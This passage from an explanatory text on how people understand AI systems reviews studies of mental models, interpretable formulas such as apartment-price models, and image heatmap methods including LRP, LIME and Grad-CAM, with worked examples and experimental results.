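Finally, the participants had to discover each rule from examples. If someone had told them to count commas, most would presumably have scored well, though slowly. The theory allows for this, because telling people about a concept makes it available to them. Disclosure should therefore help most where a rule is compact and aligned but obscure. It may help much less with a language model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up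 questions. Reading the model's explanation of its earlier answer raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Other researchers have separately tested, using apartment prices, whether it helps to show people a simple model's whole calculation.

### Predicting without knowing how it works

The classic example of a wrong but useful mental model concerns the household thermostat. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan and found two folk theories. In the *feedback* theory, which is roughly correct, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. In the *valve* theory, the thermostat works like a car's accelerator, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. Kempton estimated that between a quarter and half of Americans believed at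 least part of the valve theory.

The valve theory is wrong about the furnace, which runs at one speed, but it correctly implies that a lower setting uses less fuel. The real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One woman's husband, reasoning from the more accurate feedback theory, wrongly insisted that turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to warm everything up again. However, people who hold the valve theory may keep adjusting the dial when they could leave it alone.

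Similarly, one of the students whom DeVito and colleagues interviewed came to believe that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post on Instagram. She used more of them and began to reach the friends in India she was posting for. A theory that predicts well enough may be all someone needs to choose what to post, or whether to use a platform at all.

A rule of thumb may stop working when circumstances change. The woman who put shorter posts on top had a rule that fitted one collection of political posts, and a platform could make it fail by changing its algorithm or showing her a different mix. Marta, the claims handler, had the same trouble when photographs began to appear in her files. A person who knows the mechanism has some chance of seeing which changes matter. Real feeds are also personalised and keep changing, while every algorithm in the experiment was fixed and the same for everyone.

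The test was also easy in one respect, because each pair had one post from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom. Participants needed only a rough sense of which posts the algorithm favored. People can roughly know a system's tendencies and still misjudge how strong they are. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted its traits, which the researchers then measured from the model's internal activity. For empathy, the correlation between predictions and measurements was fairly high, at 0.68. But people consistently expected more of the desirable traits and less of the undesirable ones than the measurements showed. If participants had only picked the more empathetic of two chatbots, the researchers could have missed this error.

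An algorithm's mistakes are harder still to predict. Popowski and colleagues say that their theory would need extending to cover them, because spotting an error often requires knowing what an algorithm does when it fails at its aim. Their example is a feed that favours engagement and pushes down inappropriate posts. That description is enough for someone looking for entertainment, but someone who writes about past self-harm to reach others in recovery needs to know exactly which posts the algorithm pushes down.

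People face a similar problem when they decide which tasks to give a language model. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how well it will do on others. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people misjudged which questions the models would get right.

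People who can predict a machine well don't necessarily make good decisions with its help, either. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) simulated an AI that judged whether a plate of food was above a certain level of fat and was right 75% of the time. Some participants predicted the AI's answer, and others made the judgement themselves with its advice. The AI's explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised. People predicting the AI trusted and preferred the similar plates, while those making their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, even though they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues think one reason for the difference is that a prediction task forces people to study the AI, whereas someone deciding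 about a plate of food can look at the food and barely read the explanation.

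## An apartment-price model: whether showing the workings helps

People who use a social media feed have to guess its ranking rule from examples. If the rule were an interpretable model, the developer could show them the whole calculation. Experiments with apartment prices suggest that seeing the calculation often doesn't help people use a model well.

### Four kinds of interpretable model

The simplest kind is a short *linear formula*, which multiplies each fact by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results.

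A *point score* is a linear formula with small whole numbers, so people can work it out in their heads. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. Among its five items, two or more earlier arrests add a point, being 18 to 24 on release adds a point, and being 40 or over subtracts one. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2. The risks printed beside the scores fit the formula

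$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}-1)}}$$

so a score of 1 means a 50% risk and a score of 2 means 73.1%.

A *rule list* is an ordered set of conditions, and the first one that applies determines the prediction. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

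An *additive model* has a curve for each fact instead of a fixed coefficient. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, used one to forecast hourly bicycle rentals. With just two of its six facts, the formula would be

$$\text{forecast} = \text{starting value} + f(\text{temperature}) + g(\text{wind speed})$$

where *f* and *g* are curves that a person can look at separately. A warmer day, for example, could raise the forecast in spring and lower it in a heatwave.

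Because the curves are separate, a purely additive model can't represent facts that matter only in combination. For example, it can't represent the insurer's rule, which refers claims with exactly one of two documents. In an additive model, the scores for "both documents" and "neither" must add up to the same total as the scores for "only a report" and "only photographs". Under the rule, the first two scores must be low and the other two high, so no choice of curves will work. Developers can add a term for a particular pair of facts, but this makes the picture more complicated.

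### Rudin's argument

These models can look like rules of thumb, but algorithms find them by searching through data. Rudin describes the aim as making this quantity as small as possible:

$$\text{share of past cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

If *λ* is 0.01, the list includes an extra rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. The search can be very hard for a computer, but for records from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute and produced the rule list above. On those records the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, the tool used in American courts, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

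Rudin concludes that for data made up of meaningful facts, such as age or income, a black box often adds no accuracy. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained more from being able to interpret the results, which led them to correct faults in the data.

Rudin thinks that, for high-stakes decisions, adding an explanation to a black box is a poor substitute for using an interpretable model. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. An explanation can also match the outputs but give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the records, so a separate explanatory model could reproduce the predictions using race, and a defendant would then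 get a false account of the decision. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS depended on race.

Rudin's other objections are more practical. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with about 5% of forms with five answers. COMPAS also doesn't appear to count the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know this. She argues that if they could see the formula, they would know to consider the seriousness separately.

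COMPAS is an awkward example because it mainly illustrates the drawbacks of secrecy. Its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin's proposals would address both secrecy and complexity. The stronger one would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

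Her point about judges assumes that someone who sees a formula will notice what it leaves out and allow for it, an assumption that experiments can test.

### One apartment, two formulas

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. They preregistered the experiments by publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear formula.

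One version of the formula used two facts about each apartment and the other used eight. Some people saw the coefficients, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw all eight facts and, in almost every case, the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

One of the test apartments had two bathrooms and an area of 1,240 square feet. The two-fact formula gives

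$$350{,}000 \times 2 + 1{,}000 \times 1{,}240 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}680{,}000$$

The eight-fact formula keeps those numbers and adds six more terms. The additional coefficients below reproduce the predictions listed in the paper.

| Fact | Value | Coefficient (dollars) | Contribution (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 2 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Square feet | 1,240 | 1,000 | 1,240,000 |
| Bedrooms | 2 | 90,000 | 180,000 |
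| Total rooms | 4.5 | −25,000 | −112,500 |
| Days on the market | 14 | −200 | −2,800 |
| Maintenance fee (dollars) | 906 | −110 | −99,660 |
| Miles to the subway | 0.178 | 100,000 | 17,800 |
| Miles to a school | 0.225 | 100,000 | 22,500 |
| Fixed adjustment | | | −260,000 |
| **Predicted price** | | | **1,685,340** |

Many people could do the first sum in their heads, but few could do the second. The six extra terms change the prediction by only $5,340, so both versions appeared on screen rounded to $1.7 million, the price the apartment sold for.

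### Easier to predict, harder to correct

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. Those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the real price. A comparison group estimated prices without a model.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and sold for $649,000, although both versions of the model predicted over a million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Both versions predicted $1.5 million for it, because the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The invented apartment had no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates than people with one.

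A second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused participants. This table shows the reported test results converted to standard deviations (SD).

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction: two-fact formula shown, against the other three versions | 0.88 SD more accurate | 0.98 SD more accurate |
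| Following the model on ordinary apartments: two-fact formula shown, against eight-fact formula hidden | 0.06 SD apart (could be chance) | 0.06 SD apart (could be chance) |
| Estimating the three-bathroom apartment: formula shown, against formula hidden | 0.19 SD closer to the model's price | 0.34 SD closer to the model's price |

Seeing a short formula made the model's predictions much easier to guess. People who saw the long formula guessed worst, behind even those who saw no formula.

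Being able to simulate the model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions, but those who saw the short formula followed those predictions no more closely than other participants did. In the first experiment, the people who saw the short formula reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

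Seeing the model's workings kept people closer to its price for the three-bathroom apartment, even though that price was almost certainly too high. The effect was small, about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million in the first experiment and $6,700 on $150,000 in the second. For the two-bathroom apartment, showing the formula made no reliable difference to how far people departed from the model's price, yet a later analysis found larger errors among those who saw it. These two measures should mostly move together, so the mixed result makes the three-bathroom apartment the better evidence.

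Having a model affected people's accuracy much more than seeing how it worked did. In the first experiment, people with a model were 1.08 SD more accurate than people without one on ordinary apartments, but 0.56 SD less accurate on the two-bathroom apartment.

### Information overload

The third experiment, with 1,000 new people, pointed to a cause. Participants now estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This let the researchers measure *weight of advice*, or how far a person moves towards a suggestion:

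$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ is the final one and *m* is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1.1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.3 million has moved halfway, which gives 0.5. Again, people who saw the short formula didn't differ reliably from people who had the long one hidden from them. But this time, seeing the workings didn't make people worse at correcting the prices of the unusual apartments.

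Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons. People who had already priced an apartment themselves had probably noticed its odd layout. They also saw their own first estimate on screen when they gave their final answer, whereas people in the earlier experiments saw their guess of the model's prediction. An earlier number tends to pull later estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. The people in those experiments who could simulate the model best would therefore have had the most misleading anchor.

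The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and with it the anchor. It used only the two-fact formula and two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half the participants saw a red warning that this combination was unusual. The table shows how much closer people stayed to the model's price when they could see the formula.

| Apartment | No warning | With warning |
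|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | 0.37 SD closer | no difference |
| 350 square feet | 0.35 SD closer | 0.16 SD closer (could be chance) |

The harm persisted without the anchor, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The warning removed the harm for the larger apartment and roughly halved it for the smaller one, though the reduction for the smaller one could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the formula overloaded people with information, so they missed what was odd about the apartments.

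"Overload" seems a strong word for two coefficients and an adjustment, since people can hold about four chunks in mind. The formula may have drawn attention away from the number of bedrooms, which it doesn't use, or made the price look justified by showing how it was calculated. A warning would counteract either effect, so the experiment supports the warning as a remedy more strongly than it supports overload as the cause.

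These results count against Rudin's expectation about judges. People who saw the short formula could tell that it ignored bedrooms, yet they corrected less for the omission than people who couldn't see the formula. But the hidden models were the same simple formulas, so the experiments provide little evidence about her main proposal, which is to replace complicated models with simple ones. They do support her view that faults are easier to find in simple models. The researchers chose their unusual apartments by seeing from the coefficients that extra bathrooms would inflate the predicted price, which would have been harder with a neural network.

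A company could therefore let its engineers study the formula but present the model differently to customers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hiding the workings until they ask to see them.

### Which rules take longest to use

Designers who show people a set of rules need to know what makes the rules hard to use. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested this with rules about which foods or medicines suited invented aliens, so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Participants worked out a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether changing a fact would alter the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no long breaks.

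| Addition to the rules | Extra time, foods | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's result | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more line | 1.0 second | 1.2 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

New concepts had a reliable effect for both foods and medicines. Lines and items each had a reliable effect for only one of the two, and repetition had no reliable effect for either. So a designer who wants people to work quickly should worry more about new concepts than about length.

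A new concept here was a combination of conditions, such as "sleepy and indoors, or hungry". Some sets of rules named and defined the combination at the top, while others spelled it out wherever it was needed. Lage and colleagues expected the names to save time, but people took about 8 seconds longer with them for foods and 13 seconds for medicines. Perhaps the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan. A familiar term also works as a chunk because people already know what it means, whereas someone who has just learned a name may have to go back and look it up.

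None of these additions clearly affected accuracy. The researchers told people to put accuracy before speed and had already excluded those who failed the practice questions, so the experiment may understate how often complicated rules cause mistakes.

### Newer studies

Since the apartment and alien experiments, research has turned largely to additive models. Bohlen and colleagues asked 280 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals and showed half of them the model's curves. Among those who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of the people who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose it from 51.1% to 73.9%.

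People who saw the curves had an average error of 108.8 rentals, compared with 115.9 for the others. The difference could also be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed at least 1,289 people to detect one reliably. Participants saw the curves only once, before forecasting, and nobody checked whether they had studied them.

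In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) tested whether choosing a model to suit each person helps people understand it. Many models can be about equally accurate while describing the data in different ways, so the team prepared 92 additive models of bicycle rentals, which varied in the number of facts they used and the detail in their curves. In an experiment with 108 people, an algorithm learned which version suited each person in one group. It settled on different versions for different people, but they neither drew significantly better conclusions from their models nor rated them as significantly easier to understand than the comparison group did.

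More encouragingly, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that people marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings scored 18% better on average with transparent assistance than with opaque assistance. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that both AI experts and other people found a medical risk model's raw rules harder to understand than simplified displays of the same output. That study collected only ratings, so it can't show whether the simpler displays helped anyone find a mistake.

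### Can a simplified account still be a good one?

Simplified displays again face Rudin's objection that an explanation which differs from the model misrepresents it. Fleisher grants that post-hoc explanations differ from the black box in method and results, but denies that this prevents them from providing understanding.

His main example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted each other. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law still come to understand something about gases. Fleisher thinks such falsehoods can help in three ways:

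- **They make a model simple enough to grasp.** The more accurate equation for gases has extra terms and is harder to use.
- **They mark what makes little difference.** Setting the attraction between molecules to zero tells a physicist that it can usually be ignored.
- **They isolate one pattern among many.** Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are absurd, but they remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

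LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple weighted sum around one case, similarly greys out the parts of a picture that had little influence on the result. In one example, this revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

The comparison works best where people know the limits of the simplification. Physicists know when the gas law stops being accurate, but Marta, the claims handler, would not know that the formula *r* − *p* was right for claims with only a police report and wrong for claims with only photographs. Fleisher acknowledges that different methods often disagree about which facts mattered most, and he wants people to judge explanations as they judge scientific models, by how well they predict and how much they explain. His argument shows that an explanation can be inaccurate and still useful, but people have to test each one to find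 out whether it is useful. The snow explanation, for example, is easy to test by showing the model a picture of a husky in snow.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) extends the reply by pointing out that interpretable models are simplifications too, since they leave out much of the world they describe. It argues that if people can learn from a simplified model of the world, they can also learn from a simplified model of a black box, as long as they remain aware of where it differs from the original.

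With an interpretable model, people have to worry only that the formula may not match the world. With a post-hoc explanation, they also have to worry that the explanation may not match the model. Still, the apartment experiments show that the first problem can be enough to mislead people. The formula on the screen was exactly what had produced the $1.5 million price, so it was perfectly faithful to the model, but it was a bad guide to what a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment would cost.

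Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine both gaps together. Scientists often train a network on some phenomenon, explain the network, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. They argue that this inference would fail even if the model's predictions perfectly matched what happens (reliability) and the explanation perfectly matched the model (faithfulness), because neither shows that the model reaches its answers in the way the world produces them. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, which scientists then have to check against theory, other evidence or new experiments.

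Their argument concerns opaque models, but it applies just as well to a formula that anyone can read. The eight-fact formula accounts for 82% of the variation in apartment prices, and it subtracts $25,000 for every room. The coefficient is negative only because apartments with more rooms also tend to have more bedrooms and bathrooms, which the formula has already counted. An owner who reads the formula might wrongly conclude that merging her kitchen and dining room would add $25,000 to her home's value.

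## Heatmaps on images: how people interpret an explanation

The apartment formula used at most eight facts. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 50,176 pixels, and nobody could read a coefficient for each one. Developers of image classifiers often show a heatmap instead, a copy of the picture that marks the parts that contributed most to the output. People seem to work out what the marks mean largely by comparing them with what they expected to see.

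### Two ways to make a heatmap

One way to make a heatmap is to trace the classifier's output back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced a method for doing this in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method divides the classifier's score among the units in the last layer, then among the units that fed those, and so on back to the pixels.

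Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 6 for "wolf". One unit contributed 4 of that and another contributed 2, so they receive 4 and 2 points of relevance. Three-quarters of the first unit's input came from a patch of snow and a quarter from the animal's snout, so 3 of its points go to the snow and 1 to the snout. The second unit's input came equally from the snout and an ear, which get 1 point each. The snow ends up with 3 points, the snout with 2 and the ear with 1. In general, the relevance that goes from unit *k* back to unit *i* is

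$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k \times \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where *R*ₖ is the relevance of unit *k*, *a*ᵢ is the signal from unit *i*, and *w*ᵢₖ is the weight on the connection between them. The bottom of the fraction adds up everything that unit *k* received.

The points still add up to 6, but a correct total doesn't guarantee a sensible map. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that keeps the total but gives every pixel a share with the same sign as the score, so even pixels that counted against "wolf" would appear to count for it.

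LIME, the post-hoc method that fits a weighted sum around one case, doesn't require access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. For a picture, the software cuts the image into patches, hides different combinations of them and records the classifier's answer each time. With only two patches, the results might be:

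| Snow | Animal | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.9 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.8 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.3 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.2 |

The weighted sum that fits is 0.2, plus 0.6 if the snow is visible, plus 0.1 if the animal is visible. The heatmap therefore highlights the snow. A picture cut into 20 patches has more than a million combinations, so LIME tests only a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this sampling makes the explanation uncertain.

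### Comparing the map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a theory of how people interpret a heatmap. People start by assuming that the AI would label the picture as they would. They then compare the heatmap with the ones they would have drawn to justify each possible label. The more closely the heatmap matches their own map for a label, the more they come to believe that the AI chose that label.

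The theory borrows its account of closeness from the psychologist Roger Shepard. In 1987 he showed that people and animals extend what they know about one thing to another less and less as the two become more different, and that this decline is roughly exponential. For a heatmap, the formula is

$$P(c \mid \text{map}) = \frac{P(c)\,e^{-\lambda d_c}}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,e^{-\lambda d_{c'}}}$$

Here *P*(*c*) is how likely the person thought label *c* was before seeing the map, *d*꜀ is the distance between the map on the screen and the one they would have drawn for *c*, and *λ* is the decay rate. The denominator adds up the same product for every possible label, so that the final beliefs sum to 1.

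Imagine a photograph of a cat on a lead. Before seeing a heatmap, someone thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the AI said "cat" and a 0.3 chance that it said "dog". The heatmap highlights the lead. For "cat" she would have circled the whiskers and ears, so the map is at distance 2 from her cat map. For "dog" she would have included the lead, so it is at distance 1 from her dog map. With a decay rate of 1:

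| Label | Belief before | Likelihood of the map | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 | *e*⁻² = 0.135 | 0.095 | 0.46 |
| Dog | 0.3 | *e*⁻¹ = 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.54 |

She now thinks "dog" slightly more likely. (Yang and colleagues measure distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Distances of 0.8 and 0.4 with a decay rate of 2.5 would give the same result.)

With two labels, only the difference between the distances matters. If the heatmap had highlighted a flowerpot and been equally far from both of her maps, her belief in "cat" would have stayed at 0.7, however strange the heatmap looked.

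### Testing the theory on 89 pictures

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs and ResNet-50, a network that labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the network had given it. One was the true label, and the other was the network's answer if it had made a mistake, or a label it often confused with the true one if it hadn't. After exclusions, there were 41 participants who saw only the photographs and 46 who also saw heatmaps.

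To make each heatmap, the researchers covered the photograph with 1,000 random masks and averaged them, giving more weight to those that left the AI favouring the target label. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people marked the regions they thought important for the true label or for the other one. The researchers averaged these drawings to represent the heatmaps that people would draw.

The regression results give these average rates of correct prediction:

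| | No heatmap | With heatmap | Theory's forecast with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| AI right | 86% | 83% | 84% |

Heatmaps helped people predict the AI's label when the AI was wrong, though their predictions were still slightly less accurate than a coin toss. One photograph showed a toaster that the AI had labelled "quill". People who saw only the photograph mostly expected "toaster", but the heatmap led people to choose "quill". However, the heatmap made predictions worse for 33 of the 89 photographs.

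The theory's forecasts for individual photographs correlated strongly with people's success (0.86). Some of that correlation was expected, because the forecasts started from the guesses of people who had seen the same photographs without heatmaps. In a stricter test, the theory predicted people's success better than a model that used only those guesses. It also did better, though by a smaller margin, than a version that measured distance by adding up the differences between pixels.

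A third rival model replaced Shepard's curve with one that doesn't fall steadily with distance, and it performed about as badly as a model that ignored the heatmaps. This supports the idea that closer maps persuade people more, but it doesn't show that the decline is exponential, because the researchers didn't test other steadily falling curves.

The evidence that people project their own judgement onto the AI is weaker. Without heatmaps, participants predicted that the AI would choose the true label 73% of the time, but someone who thought the AI was accurate would make the same prediction. Bonezzi and colleagues also found that people project less onto algorithms than onto human decision-makers. A test using photographs that people tend to mislabel would distinguish between the two explanations.

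The theory also describes a comparison made by one person, but the experiment used the average drawings of other people. The researchers excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew maps for the true label because their drawings differed too much from the rest. The test is therefore stronger evidence about groups than about individuals with unusual expectations.

### When a faithful map misleads

The formula does not include whether the heatmap is faithful to the AI, which helps explain how an accurate map can mislead someone. Suppose an AI correctly labels a photograph "boat", but mainly because of the water, since most boats in its training pictures were afloat. The alternative label is "lakeside". Someone starts with a belief of 0.8 in "boat", and would mark the hull for "boat" and the water for "lakeside".

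| Heatmap | Distance from boat map | Distance from lakeside map | Belief in "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.80 |
| Faithful: marks the water | 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Unfaithful: marks the hull | 0.5 | 2 | 0.95 |

The faithful heatmap makes the viewer less likely to predict the right label. She is more confident in that label when she sees the unfaithful heatmap, but for the wrong reason, and she won't expect the AI to call an empty stretch of water a boat.

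Researchers who build heatmap methods know that a map can look right without being faithful. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that when a model relies on an object's surroundings, an unfaithful map may still fall on the object, while a faithful one would fall outside it. Checking the maps against an outline of the object would then favor the unfaithful one. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes a common alternative, the deletion test, in which researchers remove the most strongly marked pixels first and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls. This test is also imperfect, because a picture with holes in it is unlike the pictures the model was trained on.

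Users rarely have such tests, so they have to judge by appearance. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) used a simulated AI to control what participants saw, and found that people were more likely to agree with a prediction when the explanation fitted their intuitions. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 studies of heatmaps on images, found a similar bias. People tend to infer that the AI is right when a heatmap marks informative areas.

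Telling people to ignore their intuitions wouldn't solve this. Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation derived from a model can help someone predict what the model will do, but can't reveal the model's errors unless the person already knows something about the task. For example, a heatmap that highlights snow reveals a flaw in a wolf detector only to someone who knows that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf.

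### Do heatmaps help people predict a classifier?

For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online for three prediction tasks and analysed the results of about 240 in each. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so a heatmap could not give away the answer.

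In the first task, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, another classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of each classifier's answers were wrong, so that people couldn't succeed just by recognising the animals.

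The researchers compared six kinds of heatmap. Two were Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from activity late in the network, and SmoothGrad, which averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over several noisy copies of the picture. They also included a decoy, a map of what naturally catches the eye, made without the classifier. This table shows the average accuracy over the three tests.

| Seen while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
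|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Decoy | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |

Grad-CAM gave the largest improvement for huskies and wolves, and SmoothGrad was the only method that reliably helped with both that task and the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The decoy shows that the improvements didn't come just from people paying more attention because the pictures were coloured.

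Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox heatmaps failed because a heatmap shows *where* the classifier found its evidence but not *what* it found there. A mark on snow is enough to suggest a rule, but a mark on a fox's ear could mean the classifier used the ear's size, shape or colour. Heatmaps also helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. Low faithfulness doesn't seem to explain the failure, since the fox heatmaps scored about as well as the others on the deletion test, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful across the first two tasks.

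The theory of Yang and colleagues gives a similar reason. Someone asked to mark what makes an animal a kit fox, and then what makes one a red fox, would probably circle the ears and face both times. Any heatmap would then differ about equally from both drawings and would barely change the person's belief. The comparison is loose because the people predicting the fox classifier's answers saw no heatmap during the test.

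The studies Müller reviewed show much the same pattern. Heatmaps most consistently helped people find biases and bugs, such as a classifier's reliance on the background. They didn't help people understand why a classifier confused similar-looking classes. They rarely helped people label the pictures themselves, and when they did, it was mostly when the AI was right. When the task was to understand the AI, heatmaps were usually more useful if it was wrong, as in the toaster experiment.

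Heatmaps can be risky even for finding bugs, since professional developers sometimes spotted an apparent problem in a few of them and stopped looking for others. In two studies, participants who saw heatmaps were less willing to recommend a biased AI for sale, but didn't reject it completely.

In the more recent experiment, Baer and colleagues had people predict labels for jagged curves, so participants couldn't rely on recognizing familiar objects. The heatmaps also didn't show what to look for in the areas they marked. Even with perfectly placed heatmaps, some participants did very well while others stayed near chance. Moving the heatmaps off target mainly reduced the number who did well. When only 70% of the marked area was right, nobody scored above 75%.

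Another problem, unrelated to accuracy, was that 23 of the 200 participants described only the coloured areas when asked what pattern the AI used, and did not mention the curve underneath. One answered that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

### Perceiving, comprehending and interpreting

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) offers a model for describing such failures, called CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations). It divides the process of understanding an explanation into three stages and identifies which quality of the explanation supports each one.

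| Stage | Quality that supports it | What could go wrong with a heatmap of a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Legibility | The person can't tell the red area from the background. |
| Comprehending | Readability | She sees the red but thinks it marks a mistake. |
| Interpreting | Interpretability | She knows that red marks evidence but wrongly concludes that the AI recognises scales. |

"Legibility" here means only how clearly someone can see the parts of an explanation, which is narrower than its usual meaning in discussions of machine decisions. Knowing how heatmaps work helps people comprehend them, and knowing about the subject and the AI helps people interpret them. The people who wrote only about hot areas had evidently perceived the colours, so their trouble probably came at a later stage.

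The researchers tested CUE by changing the colours of heatmaps. They showed 455 people 16 pictures with heatmaps and asked whether the AI had labelled each picture correctly. Each person saw heatmaps from one of three methods (relevance propagation, Grad-CAM or LIME) in three colour schemes. One scheme, Cividis, was designed for people with colour-vision deficiency. Seventy-eight participants reported a visual impairment, most often colour blindness.

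Participants correctly judged whether the AI was right only 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, although their average confidence was 73%. The reported error rates imply that they accepted about 70% of the AI's correct answers and 67% of its wrong ones. Neither the colour scheme nor visual impairment made a reliable difference to accuracy.

People with impairments did report less confidence, more effort and less efficiency. The table shows the size of these gaps on a scale from 0, where the groups don't differ, to 1, where everyone without an impairment gave a better rating than everyone with one.

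| Colour scheme | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, white and red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
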